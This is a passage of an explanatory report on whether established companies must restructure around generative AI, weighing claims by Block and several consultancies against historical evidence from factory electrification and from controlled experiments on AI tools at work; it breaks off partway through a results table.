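# Whether established firms must reorganise around AI, and what AI adoption has returned so far

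## The claim that established firms must rebuild around AI

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images and other material in response to instructions. Newer versions, usually called agents, also carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Companies now spend billions of dollars a year to give their staff these tools, but most have not worked out what to do next, as Emily Peck reported in *AI's anti-change agents* (2026) for the news site Axios. Many chief executives, consultants and investors say that the tools pay off only if a company reorganises itself around them, and that a company that fails to do so will lose to rivals that have reorganised or were built around AI from the start.

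Here, an established firm is a company whose organisation predates capable generative AI. An AI-native firm is one whose founders designed its products, staffing and processes assuming that AI would do much of the work. Restructuring around AI means changing workflows, roles, reporting lines or headcount because of AI. It does not include giving existing staff a chatbot or coding assistant and changing nothing else.

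Other sources use the label "AI-native" differently. Kim and Koning (2026), in *AI-Native Firms*, apply it to startups built around AI capabilities. They found these startups were 25% smaller than others in the same industry and cohort, with proportionally fewer managers and entry-level workers, at similar valuations. The size gap was 12% in a broader sample of venture-backed companies, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* Both figures compare startups with other startups, so neither measures how AI-native firms fare against established ones. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a typology of AI use in organisations, limits the term to firms whose core business is AI development. The consultancy Bain uses it for any organisation that has rebuilt its workflows, data and agents to change how it competes, and IBM's *What is AI native?* also allows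 for older enterprises.

An established firm can therefore become AI-native in Bain's sense but not in Kim and Koning's. Bain's consultants also come close to making success part of the definition. They credit AI-native enterprises with "an advantage no competitor can close simply by spending more", so a company whose rebuild failed would presumably not qualify.

### Who makes the claim, and what they sell

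Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, announced on 26 February 2026 that Block would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, he wrote that most companies were late to see what AI tools had changed, and that within a year the majority would "reach the same conclusion and make similar structural changes". He added that he would rather Block act on its own terms than be "forced into it reactively". He implied, but did not say, that other companies would be forced to change.

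In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Dorsey and Botha observe that one leader can manage only about three to eight people, so large organisations need layers of managers, and each layer slows the flow of information. Block's staff work remotely and leave records of nearly everything, including code, decisions, discussions and plans. Dorsey and Botha argue that an AI system could use those records to maintain a running picture of the company and give each employee the context that a manager used to pass down. Three roles would then remain: specialists who build and operate things, people who own a particular problem for a period such as 90 days, and "player-coaches" who do the work while training others. They argue that giving everyone an AI assistant merely "makes the existing structure work slightly better without changing it". The essay appeared only weeks after the cuts, as Munis (2026)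 noted in Fortune, and Dorsey and Botha concede that Block is at an early stage and that parts of the plan will probably break. In a podcast interview, Sequoia's *Jack Dorsey*, Dorsey said there were about five layers between himself and any employee and that he hoped to reach two or three within the year.

Dorsey and Botha argue that, to survive, a company must both restructure and understand something that is hard to understand, a condition that short versions of the claim tend to omit. They believe Block has such an understanding through its records of both sides of millions of transactions. They say a company without it can cut staff and enjoy better margins for a few quarters, but will "eventually get absorbed by something smarter".

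Dorsey and Roelof Botha both have a financial interest in the outcome. According to Block's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), Dorsey held about 48.8 million shares and 42.2% of the votes in March 2026, and his total pay for 2025 was $2.75. At the year-end 2025 share price, that stake was worth roughly $3.2 billion. Block's shares rose nearly 18% the day after the announcement, as Angelo reported in *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff* (2026). Botha sits on Block's board and comes from Sequoia, a venture capital firm that holds Block shares and backs startups.

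Rob Hornby, co-chief executive of the consultancy AlixPartners, told Peck in November 2026 that putting technology into an organisation has never transformed it by itself. "Almost every company in the world needs to do a substantive transformation," he said, acknowledging that this is "a massive creator of demand" for his trade. Ten months earlier, in AlixPartners' *Sure, AI is speeding up work* (2026), he had called AI mainly an excuse for layoffs that had other causes, and said that chief executives were not yet seeing productivity gains. The two statements are compatible only if transformation will deliver what the tools so far have not, and that claim needs evidence.

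Consultants at BCG (2026) argue that companies starting from scratch threaten established firms because they have no inherited headcount, offices or workflows, so their costs in knowledge work are far lower. An established firm that adds AI closes only part of the gap, they argue, because everyone can buy the same tools and the advantage lies in architecture and talent. A new company can also do this without taking many customers, by selling the most profitable slice of the business as a separate product and leaving the low-margin remainder. The consultants think the customer-service startups Sierra and Decagon are doing this by charging for each case their AI agents resolve. They think established firms with real scale, trusted relationships, physical assets or data that their own products continuously generate may pull ahead, and they see mid-sized companies being squeezed from both sides.

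Bain advises firms to pick a few areas where AI changes the economics of the business and rebuild those from the ground up. However, Bain also reports that AI-focused reorganisations do significantly worse than other kinds of organisational change, and that fewer than 40% of the employees in its survey found the scope and rationale of these reorganisations clear. In *The AI reset is here*, Dewar (2026), a senior partner at McKinsey, a third large consultancy, quotes a medical-technology chief executive on the need to redesign the business: "If we wait, it will be done for us". She had asked each member of that executive team to stand at a spot showing how much of the business needed a complete redesign, and all of them stood between 80% and 100%, though this reflects the opinion of only one team.

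In *Your Startup Is Probably Dead On Arrival*, Steve Blank tells founders of companies more than two years old that their business plan is probably obsolete and their technology and team are probably out of date. He is writing to startup founders, though, and his example is a startup he invested in. A young company that must soon raise money from investors who have moved to AI faces a pressure that a profitable manufacturer does not. Blank also lists things worth keeping, including customer relationships, proprietary data and regulatory approvals, and established firms often have plenty of those.

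A Forrester analyst, in *The Future Of AI Consulting Services Is Disruptively Bright*, describes technology chiefs "drowning in AI consulting pitches", then agrees that every company must reinvent itself. The claim may still be true, since someone who sells reorganisation may well know a good deal about it, but the number of people who are confident in it is poor evidence that it is.

### Three claims in one

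What these people assert together is easier to test in pieces:

1. AI tools added to an unchanged organisation return little.
2. Restructuring around AI produces the return.
3. Firms that do not restructure will lose to rivals.

People who hold one of these three claims usually hold them all, and tend to offer evidence for one as if it supported the others, but one can be true while another is false.

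If AI tools return little in an unchanged firm, the reason might be that the firm hasn't reorganised, or that the tools are not yet good enough at its work. In the second case, the firm would reorganise and still gain little. Disappointing results from AI pilots are equally consistent with both explanations.

Even if restructuring is profitable, the tools might also be profitable without it, though less so. Restructuring would then be a good investment but not a requirement for getting a return. Firms that did not restructure would not necessarily be in danger, either. A bank with a licence and millions of settled customers can forgo a profitable change for years, and a slow firm may be able to copy what its rivals have learned at a lower cost.

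Firms that don't reorganise could also lose to rivals even if reorganising helps no one. In *We graded 500+ enterprise software companies against AI disruption*, AlixPartners consultants describe quickly coding a tool for a client, which cancelled its subscription to a leading software product the next day. The vendor lost that sale because its customer could suddenly make the product, so flattening the vendor's management would not have brought the customer back.

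Here, a firm is forced to restructure if staying as it is would lose it enough customers, profit, funding or staff to threaten its survival or independence, and if restructuring would prevent the loss. Block's cuts in February 2026 do not clearly fit this definition. Dorsey said that the business was strong and the company not in trouble, and he attributed the cuts partly to overhiring during the pandemic. Similar cuts at other firms would not settle whether those firms were forced. The economist Anton Korinek told Angelo that once a few companies start, "competitive forces may induce others to follow suit", which would be force in this sense. But a chief executive who has watched another company's shares jump 18% has a reason to copy it whether or not AI has made anyone more productive. Boards also apply pressure. One recruiter told Peck that companies were replacing 20% to 30% of their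 executive team for failing to drive the change.

A useful test would compare similar firms that did and did not restructure, to see whether those that did not are losing to competitors. BCG argues that revenue and customers can look intact while profit falls, so the comparison should cover margins as well as market share. That is a fair point, but BCG's consultants also say that the damage may become visible too late, which makes their warning hard to refute. AlixPartners says that 24% of more than 500 private-equity-owned software companies "may not survive". That figure is the share its consultants rated weak both on exclusive data and on industry specialisation, not a count of failures. For companies whose defences are gone, they advise an orderly wind-down, which does not support the case for restructuring. Dorsey's prediction is easier to test because it has a deadline, the end of February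 2027, although he did not define "similar".

Like "AI-native", "restructuring" is poorly defined. To Dorsey it means removing managers and nearly half the staff, to Bain it means rebuilding a few areas, and to Dewar's executives it means redesigning almost the whole business, so evidence that one of these changes worked is not evidence that the others would.

### What counts as a return

Most disputes about whether AI pays are partly about what to measure. The measures run roughly in sequence from a worker's output to the owner's financial returns, and a gain can shrink or disappear at each step.

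*Time saved* is the number of hours workers no longer need for the same tasks, whatever they do with those hours. Another measure is *counts of activity*. For example, Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, reported in the company's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* that each engineer was shipping over 40% more production code than in September. This figure doesn't measure whether customers wanted the code.

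*Labour productivity* is output divided by the number of workers or hours worked. Economists often measure output by sales, which makes a price rise look like a productivity gain. *Total factor productivity*, or TFP, is output divided by all measured inputs combined, including labour, equipment and software. It is the stricter test because a firm can raise output per worker by spending heavily on machines. TFP calculated from sales is called revenue-based TFP.

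*EBIT*, earnings before interest and taxes, is a standard measure of operating profit, or revenue minus the costs of running the business. It matters to owners, but it combines AI's effects with everything else that affects profit. Block's adjusted operating income, a similar figure that leaves out certain items, grew 46% in the last quarter of 2025 over a year earlier. In the same quarter, the volume of loans from its Cash App Borrow product more than tripled, so the total doesn't show how much AI contributed. Layoffs make AI's effect even harder to isolate, because a smaller payroll raises EBIT even if the AI does nothing.

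*Return on investment* (ROI) is the gain from a project minus its cost, divided by its cost. It is the most direct measure of whether AI pays off, but calculating it requires a figure for the gain. One executive at a dinner that Peck attended had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of the value it had created, so that company's ROI is unknown.

A hypothetical firm shows how far the measures can differ. It employs 1,000 people at a cost of $100 million a year. AI tools save 3% of their hours, or about 72 minutes per employee in a 40-hour week. The saved time is worth $3 million a year in wages, and the tools cost $2 million, or $2,000 per employee. If all the saved time becomes useful output, the ROI is (3 − 2) / 2, or +50%. If only a third of it does, and the rest goes to longer meetings, slower work or unnecessary tasks, the gain is $1 million and the ROI is (1 − 2) / 2,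 or −50%. The firm breaks even when two thirds of the saved time becomes useful output.

The table shows the other measures for the same firm, assuming for simplicity that payroll was its only cost before AI, that its output was worth $100 million, and that it sells the extra output for what the hours cost.

| Measure | All saved time becomes output | A third does |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved | 3% | 3% |
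| Labour productivity | about +3% | about +1% |
| TFP | about +1% | about −1% |
| EBIT | +$1 million | −$1 million |
| ROI on AI spending | +50% | −50% |

In the right-hand column, workers truthfully report that they save time and output per worker rises, but the firm loses money. An employee survey could therefore show time savings while the firm's accounts show a loss, and both could be accurate.

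Suppose the same firm reorganises at a one-time cost of $1.5 million, and all of the saved time becomes output instead of a third. In the first year it gains $3 million and spends $3.5 million, an ROI of −14%. From the second year the ROI is +50%, compared with −50% without the reorganisation. But the reorganisation adds only $2 million a year to the gain. If it cost $6 million, it would take three years to pay for itself, and the firm would show a large loss after the first.

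## Why a new technology can require a new organisation

One can easily model a firm whose AI tools lose money until it reorganises. Economists who think real firms behave this way usually point to the electrification of American factories. The economic historian Paul David compared computers with electrification in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator), when computers were spreading quickly through the American economy while productivity growth was close to historic lows. David pointed out that electric power had also taken decades to pay off, because it required much more than replacing one power source with another.

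### From one steam engine to a motor on each machine

In a typical factory of the early 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory.

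Manufacturers first drove machinery with electricity in about 1883. They usually replaced the steam engine with one or more electric motors and changed nothing else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor turned 1,200 looms through the old shafts. This paid off in some places. Small workshops often found electricity cheaper than a small steam engine, and mills could now run on water power from some distance away. Steam was still cheaper for factories that used a lot of power.

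In the 1890s some factory owners divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, ran on 43 motors. Owners could shut down one department without stopping the others and gather related operations in one shop. Coal use typically fell by 20% to 25%. But fuel accounted for only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of making a product, so the saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

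The larger gains came when owners put a motor on each machine and removed the shafts. They could then arrange the machines in the order the work passed through them, run cranes overhead where the belts had been, and extend the building without rehanging any shafts. Francis Crocker, an engineering professor, reported in 1901 that output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The figure may be too high, because Crocker was summarising manufacturers' own estimates, which enthusiasts for electricity had presented at technical meetings. Even so, it is many times the saving on fuel.

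Electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, about 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. The productivity gains came at the end of that period, about 40 years after the first factory motor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, calculate that total factor productivity in American manufacturing (output relative to the capital and labour used) grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, so a few industries cannot explain the result.

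The change was slow partly because many owners had working factories built around shafts, and scrapping them early was unprofitable. Equipping a factory with individual motors also cost more. Each motor had to be strong enough for its own machine's heaviest load, so total motor capacity was often five to seven times what a shared motor would have needed. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines to take a motor, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30% of their range. Power from utilities became much cheaper only after 1914–17. Part of the delay was therefore a wait for the technology to mature, which reorganising could not have removed.

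Farm tractors were slow to spread for a similar reason. They caught on in the American Wheat Belt in the 1920s but took another two decades to become common in the Corn Belt, according to Rinehart's (2026) testimony to a US Senate committee, *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*. Early tractors did only a narrow range of jobs, so most corn farmers waited for better ones.

David and Wright give a second cause for the surge of the 1920s. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the real hourly wage in industry was 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer. David and Wright think these labour changes and electrification reinforced each other, so the whole 5% cannot be credited to new factory layouts.

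### Computers and decentralised firms

Economists call two changes *complementary* when each is worth more to a firm that also makes the other. For example, arranging machines in the order of the work was hard while a shaft powered them, and giving each machine its own motor was a modest improvement if nobody moved the machines. Either of two complementary changes may still be worth making alone, but a partial change can be worse than none if the new parts clash with the old ones.

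*Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2012), a review of research on computers in business in the 1980s and 1990s, describes a medical-products manufacturer it calls MacroMed. The company bought flexible, computer-controlled machines to make a greater variety of products. It also abolished piece rates, let workers schedule the machines and encouraged teamwork. The results still fell well short of what managers expected. Workers had learned on the old equipment that stopping a machine to switch products was wasteful, so they kept the new machines running on one product for as long as possible, and half-finished goods piled up. Management eventually moved the equipment to a new site with a handpicked group of young employees who had few old habits. Productivity rose so much that managers had the factory windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

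MacroMed had already changed its pay system and formal lines of authority when the machines performed worse than expected, so a company can announce a reorganisation and still have most of it left to do.

Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002), in *Information Technology, Workplace Organization, and the Demand for Skilled Labor*, tested for the same pattern across many firms. They surveyed about 400 large firms on who made decisions, how skilled the workforce was and how much the firm invested in training, and compared the answers with computer use and productivity. Firms with more computers tended to give individuals and teams more authority and to employ more educated staff. Brynjolfsson and Hitt report three main figures from this work:

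- Firms more decentralised than the median had a 13% greater "IT elasticity" than the median firm. This elasticity is the percentage rise in output associated with a 1% rise in computer capital.
- The same firms invested 10% more in IT.
- Firms in the top half for both IT and decentralisation were on average 5% more productive than firms in the top half for only one.

The 5% figure is weaker evidence of complementarity than it looks. If computers and decentralisation each raised productivity by 5% and had no effect on each other, firms with both would still be about 5% ahead of firms with only one. Complementarity requires computers to add more in decentralised firms than in centralised ones, and the elasticity figure comes closer to showing that.

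In a separate study of more than 600 firms between 1987 and 1994, Brynjolfsson and Hitt compared changes in computer spending with changes in productivity. Over a single year, the benefits of computers roughly equalled their costs. Over longer periods, the measured benefits were two to eight times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt suggest that the one-year figure captures the direct effect of computers and the longer-run figure captures their effect combined with reorganisation, which would mean that computers roughly broke even in firms that did not reorganise.

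Better-run firms may be quicker both to buy computers and to delegate, which would produce the same correlations. Brynjolfsson and Hitt acknowledge that some of the causation runs in both directions, and they cite a study in which factories with more advanced technology had often been more productive before they installed it. When they allowed for fixed differences between firms, the measured effect of IT fell by about half. They attribute the drop to slowly changing organisational practices, but good management in general could also explain it. Their statistical corrections for reverse causation usually made the estimated effect of IT larger.

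These studies support a kind of reorganisation in which employees make more of the decisions and the firm hires and trains more skilled people. Dorsey's plan to cut management layers at Block partly resembles this, but the survey did not test whether cutting nearly half the staff helps.

### The bottleneck example

Suppose a team takes 10 weeks to produce a software product, and writing code takes two of them. The team spends the other eight deciding what to build, designing it, testing it, getting approvals and releasing it. The team works on one product at a time, 50 weeks a year.

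| Change | Coding | Everything else | Total | Products a year | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | 5.0 | |
| Coding time halved | 1 | 8 | 9 | 5.6 | 11% |
| Coding instant | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6.3 | 25% |
| Everything else halved | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8.3 | 67% |
| Both halved | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10.0 | 100% |

However good the coding tool becomes, it cannot raise throughput by more than 25%, because the other eight weeks remain. Programmers call this limit Amdahl's law. If coding takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, throughput rises by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). With *p* = 0.2 and *s* = 2, that is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11. At a company where coding takes 20% of the total time, the 40% rise in code per engineer that Block reported would increase the number of finished products by about 6%.

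The table also shows complementarity. Halving the coding time adds about 0.6 products a year to the original process and about 1.7 to the one where everything else takes four weeks. The same tool adds about three times as much output in the faster process.

In this example, whether the firm needs to reorganise depends on what fills the other eight weeks. If people spend them writing specifications and test plans, AI tools may shorten that work too, and the firm could get much of the 100% without changing its reporting lines. If a finished feature spends three of those weeks waiting for four departments to sign it off, a faster tool won't shorten the wait, and somebody has to decide that two of the departments no longer need to approve it. The case for restructuring is therefore strongest where most of the delay is waiting.

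The largest gain in the table, 67%, involves no AI. A firm that could have made this gain by cutting approvals, but hadn't, was presumably badly run or had reasons for keeping them, such as regulation or expensive past mistakes. AI strengthens the case for cutting approvals, because each remaining week of delay holds up more work when coding is faster, but it doesn't remove those reasons.

When separate teams handle each stage and work queues up between them, the slowest stage sets the pace, so faster coding doesn't speed up the whole process unless coding was the slowest stage. If the extra code takes reviewers another week to check, the team is back to 10 weeks.

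### Why established firms may fail to reorganise

Henderson and Clark's *Architectural Innovation* (1990) offers one explanation of why capable companies miss changes of this kind. An architectural innovation changes how the parts of a product fit together while leaving the parts themselves mostly familiar. Over the years, a company's departments, communication channels and habits of solving problems come to reflect its knowledge of how the parts fit together. When the arrangement changes, that knowledge becomes useless or misleading, but staff find this hard to notice because the parts look the same. Henderson and Clark studied makers of the optical equipment that prints circuits on computer chips, an industry that went through several such changes. They were writing about products, so applying their idea to a company's workflows is an extension, though MacroMed's workers made much the same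 mistake with their machines.

Clayton Christensen's *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) attributed the failure of established firms to incentives. A new product often starts out cheaper than an established firm's product but worse by the standards of that firm's best customers. The firm sensibly listens to those customers and ignores a small, low-margin market. The newcomer's product improves until it is good enough for the best customers too, and by then the newcomer has lower costs. Christensen usually advised firms to set up a separate unit with its own costs and customers, much as MacroMed did with its new site. This is a much smaller step than restructuring the whole company.

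BCG's consultants describe an attack that starts with the most profitable part of the business instead. Christensen's mechanism gives little reason to expect an established firm to fail there, because the firm has a strong incentive to defend its best margins. It could still fail because it can't change fast enough, which is closer to Henderson and Clark's argument.

A firm can be hard to copy even when its tools are easy to get. Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimate that taking orders directly and building each computer on demand gave Dell a production-cost advantage of as much as 10%. Its rivals could buy the same order-taking software, but many of them sold through shops and held weeks of stock.

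### Why some may not need to

David Teece argued in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) that inventors often lose the profits of an invention to others because, when it is easy to imitate, the money goes to whoever owns the *complementary assets* needed to sell it, such as factories, distribution, service networks and brands. The British company EMI developed the CT scanner but later left the business, while General Electric, which already sold and serviced medical equipment in hospitals, became a leading supplier. Anyone can buy access to the leading AI models, so by Teece's reasoning much of the gain should go to firms with licences, customers and data, many of them established. BCG's consultants start from the same fact but say the advantage lies in architecture and talent. Which view is right for a given industry depends on whether a good AI workflow is harder to copy than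 a customer base, and the answer is likely to differ between an online design studio and a hospital supplier.

Established firms may also be able to use AI agents without rebuilding their systems, because an agent can work in the software a company already has, with access rights the company already knows how to grant. A bank, for example, does not have to replace its core records system before an agent can look up an account. But if an agent files a purchase request in four seconds and a manager still takes three days to approve it, the firm is in much the same position as the mill owner who replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts.

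Companies also usually rent AI by subscription, so they can try it without much capital and stop if it fails. Similarly, in 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers electric motors and install them for free. Devine found that utilities had more success with firms building new factories than with firms that already had their own generators. Low upfront costs help established firms experiment, but they help new competitors at least as much.

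Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, thinks subscriptions are the small part of what AI costs a company. In an essay for the research group EIG, he argues that companies must also train workers, restructure and design new processes to gain from AI. Accounting systems rarely record that spending as investment. This is the basis of the productivity J-curve, in which early statistics understate a technology's effects. Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimate that for every dollar of computer capital, a typical large firm had built up $4 to $19 of intangible assets such as software, staff skills and new processes. If AI is similar, a firm paying $2 million a year for tools should expect reorganisation to cost far more than the $1.5 million in the earlier example.

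### How far the comparison with electricity goes

Firms are first using AI much as they first used electricity. Factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, and many companies now give each employee an assistant and leave the process unchanged. In both cases, the saving on the original task can be small compared with what a redesign might bring. New sites also have an advantage because they have nothing to scrap.

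But factories could benefit from electric power without reorganising completely. Owners who put machines in groups gained better-organised shops and lower fuel bills, decades before most factories had a motor on every machine. Some major power sources also don't require a new kind of factory. Devine notes that manufacturers kept much the same factory design and machine layout when they switched from water to steam in the nineteenth century. Rinehart's testimony uses a classification by Baily and colleagues, who separate "lightbulbs", which raise productivity simply by spreading, from "dynamos", which need reorganisation first. They place generative AI closer to the dynamo. It could be both, as electricity was, since factory owners could install electric lamps without rearranging their machines.

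The obstacles differ too. A factory owner who removed the shafts could be sure they were gone. The equivalent in an office is a set of approvals, habits and job titles, which are easier to abolish on paper but can persist in practice. The technology is also less settled. A manufacturer who rearranged a factory around electric motors in 1925 could expect the layout to suit them for many years, whereas a company that designs its workflows around the weaknesses of this year's AI models may have to redesign them next year. That is a reason to reorganise in small, reversible steps, or to wait. Dorsey and Botha argue that AI can also take over some of the coordinating work that managers do, which electric motors could not. If they are right, reorganisation could matter more for AI than it did for electricity.

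David and Wright themselves warn against using the timetable of electric power to predict the future of computers. They write that a resemblance between two sets of statistics is more likely to be coincidence than evidence of the same cause. Their comparison of countries also complicates the case for moving early. Britain electrified its factories later than the United States but had caught up by the end of the 1930s, because it could adopt methods that others had already worked out. But its manufacturing productivity grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, far below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright think weaker provision for training workers was part of the reason.

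This evidence doesn't show that factories which kept their shafts went out of business. Devine traces how the technology spread but doesn't track which owners failed, and some old plants lasted a long time. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric was still recommending group drive for many uses, and a shoe factory in Maine ran its machines from an electrically driven line shaft until 1962.

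## Controlled experiments: from one worker's task to a firm's revenue

Researchers can run experiments on AI adoption, which they can't do for the American factories that removed their shafts in the 1920s. They randomly choose which workers or firms get a tool, so the two groups start out alike, and a later gap between them comes from the tool or from chance. This removes the selection problem in the studies of computers, which left it unclear how much of the gain came from good management.

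Most of these experiments provide an AI tool without changing the organisation, so they directly test the claim that AI returns little in an unchanged firm. One large experiment instead tested reorganisation by showing startups how other companies had built their work around AI.

### One worker, one task

A large American software company gave its customer-support agents an AI assistant in stages, and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) compared agents who already had it with those still waiting. Across 5,172 agents, the assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 14% to 15%, as Imas reports in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence. Less experienced agents gained 30% to 35%, while the most skilled gained very little and the quality of their work sometimes slipped. Because the company chose the order of the rollout, the study is close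 to an experiment but not quite one. The assistant also predates ChatGPT, so these figures may not hold for current models.

The agents' jobs stayed the same, which counts against the idea that tools do nothing until a firm reorganises. But customers don't have more problems when agents solve them faster, so the company makes money from the gain only if it needs fewer agents or if quicker help keeps customers it would have lost.

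In 2023 Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, with 758 consultants at BCG. According to Imas's summary, on tasks that suited the model, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. On tasks beyond the model's abilities, they did 19 percentage points worse than consultants without it, apparently because they trusted confident wrong answers. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a journal published the research only in March 2026, when GPT-4 was three years old.

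A second trial at BCG tested whether AI lets people do work they weren't trained for. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 573 consultants data-science tasks outside their skills. Those with ChatGPT outscored the others on all three tasks but fell short of experienced data scientists, and afterwards they were no better at answering technical questions without it. Cruces and colleagues (2026) found something similar with an assistant using a newer model, GPT-4.1, which closed about three quarters of the gap between more and less educated Argentine adults on a business problem. Most of the gap returned in a follow-up exercise without AI. A company could therefore reassign staff more freely than before, as long as those staff still have the tool.

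### Shared work

Product development usually takes several people, so an experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble comes closer to what a reorganisation would change. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) report randomly assigning 791 of its professionals to work on real product problems alone or with a colleague, and with or without AI. People working alone with AI matched the performance of pairs without it. With AI, technical and commercial specialists also differed less and came up with more balanced ideas. The experiment took place in 2024 and used GPT-4-generation models.

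The researchers measured the quality of proposed solutions. A second team member also does work after the proposal is written, such as persuading their own department to back it, so the result doesn't show that the company could halve its teams.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month trial across dozens of companies, in which half of 7,137 office workers got Microsoft's Copilot assistant inside the email, document and meeting software they already used. Regular users spent a few hours less on email each week and finished documents somewhat faster, but the time they spent in meetings did not change significantly. Workers can use AI to summarise their inboxes without consulting anyone, but shortening a meeting requires other people's agreement. The trial is good evidence that tools for individuals leave shared work largely unchanged,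 at least with the first release of Copilot. It didn't test how much a firm would gain by reorganising that work.

HCL Review's *Grounded GenAI Rewires Work* (2026) reports a smaller trial that did find changes in how people worked together. It involved 316 employees in 42 teams and tested a tool that held the company's own knowledge. Employees became more central in the company's collaboration and knowledge-sharing networks. Colleagues sought out specialists more often, while generalists had larger productivity gains. Dorsey and Botha hope to get something a little like this from Block's records, though helping colleagues find each other is very different from replacing their managers.

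*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its internal AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many employees stopped almost exactly at 200, and 31% of queries were repeats or had nothing to do with work. The company then cut the target to 100, branch by branch. Queries fell by 30%, with nearly all of the drop in repeated or non-work queries, and sales staff sold 7% more per month.

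The 7% gain is surprisingly large. If a typical employee sent about 200 queries a month, a 30% fall is roughly three fewer per working day, and skipping three pointless queries can hardly free half an hour a day. Part of the gain probably has another cause, perhaps less distraction or resentment, or some other difference between branches, since the company did not randomise their order. The safer conclusion is that an established firm can record a great deal of pointless AI use.

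The clearest trial of a redesigned process comes from medicine, though its AI is not generative. Swedish screening programmes normally have two readers examine every mammogram. Gommers and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to that system or to AI-supported screening. Imas reports that the number of readings fell by 44%, from 109,692 to 61,248, while the cancers found at screening rose from 262 to 338. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often ones the readers missed, fell from 93 to 82. Most of the reduction in readings depended on changing the rule about who reads what, since an AI that only advised the same two readers would have left the number unchanged. But the clinics changed only that rule, and staff kept the same job titles and managers.

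### Sales

A large online retailer that sells across borders tested generative AI in seven jobs in 2023 and 2024, each against a comparison group without it. Eve, who works for an AI vendor, lists the effect on sales for five of them in *An online retailer added generative AI to seven jobs*:

- A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought raised sales by 16.3%.
- A tool that rewrote shoppers' search terms raised them by 2.9%.
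- AI-written product descriptions, shown alongside the sellers' own, raised them by 2.1%.
- AI-written marketing messages produced a gain too small to tell from chance.
- AI-written advertisement titles did no better than the sellers' own.

The retailer existed before capable generative AI and added the tools one job at a time, so its higher sales show that a firm can sell more without restructuring. The gain depended on how well the job was done before. The chatbot could answer at any hour and in any language, whereas sellers were already writing decent titles. These gains are in sales, and the cost of the tools would reduce the profit from them. The chatbot's 16.3% gain would also be smaller across the whole company if many shoppers never ask a question.

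AI that only gives advice did less well. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2023) gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and the rest an ordinary business guide. After five months, the adviser had no significant average effect on revenue or profit. Businesses that were already doing well improved by about 15%, while weaker ones did 8% to 10% worse, because owners had to judge which advice to follow and some chose badly.

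The largest gain comes from a study that did not randomise AI use, which makes it weaker evidence. In 2024 a Chinese e-commerce platform built AI into the software its sellers use to run their shops. *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that using it raised monthly sales by 51.6% among sellers with annual sales below 5 million yuan, mostly through more orders. Sellers chose whether to use the tools, so the ambitious ones may have been about to grow anyway. The researchers matched users with similar non-users, and a second statistical method gave consistent results, but the best randomised result at the other retailer was less than a third as large.

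Even a third of 51.6% would be a lot for a small shop. The platform, not the shops, had worked out where AI could help, and it supplied tools that were ready to use.

### An experiment on reorganisation

Most companies have no platform to do this for them. Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning (2026) call this difficulty the mapping problem, the search for where and how AI creates value in a firm's production. They tested a remedy in *Mapping AI into Production*, an experiment on 515 startups in an accelerator, a short training programme for new companies, at the business school INSEAD in autumn 2025. According to their registered plan, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), a computer assigned each startup to one of two groups. It balanced the groups by continent, commercial progress and how many uses for AI each startup already had.

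Both groups of startups got the same technology, according to *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, Buteau's summary of the full paper. Each startup received about $25,000 worth of credits and tools from suppliers such as OpenAI and Google Cloud, and three hours of technical training a week, some of it on agents. The groups differed in the content of a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 control firms had standard lessons on identifying customers and testing business ideas, while the 255 treated firms studied how AI-native companies organised their work. The examples included Gamma, where a single product manager could release features continuously without an engineering team, and FazeShift, which had automated all eight steps of collecting payments from customers.

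The programme lasted about ten weeks, and the treated firms did better on most measures:

| Outcome | Treated firms compared with control firms |
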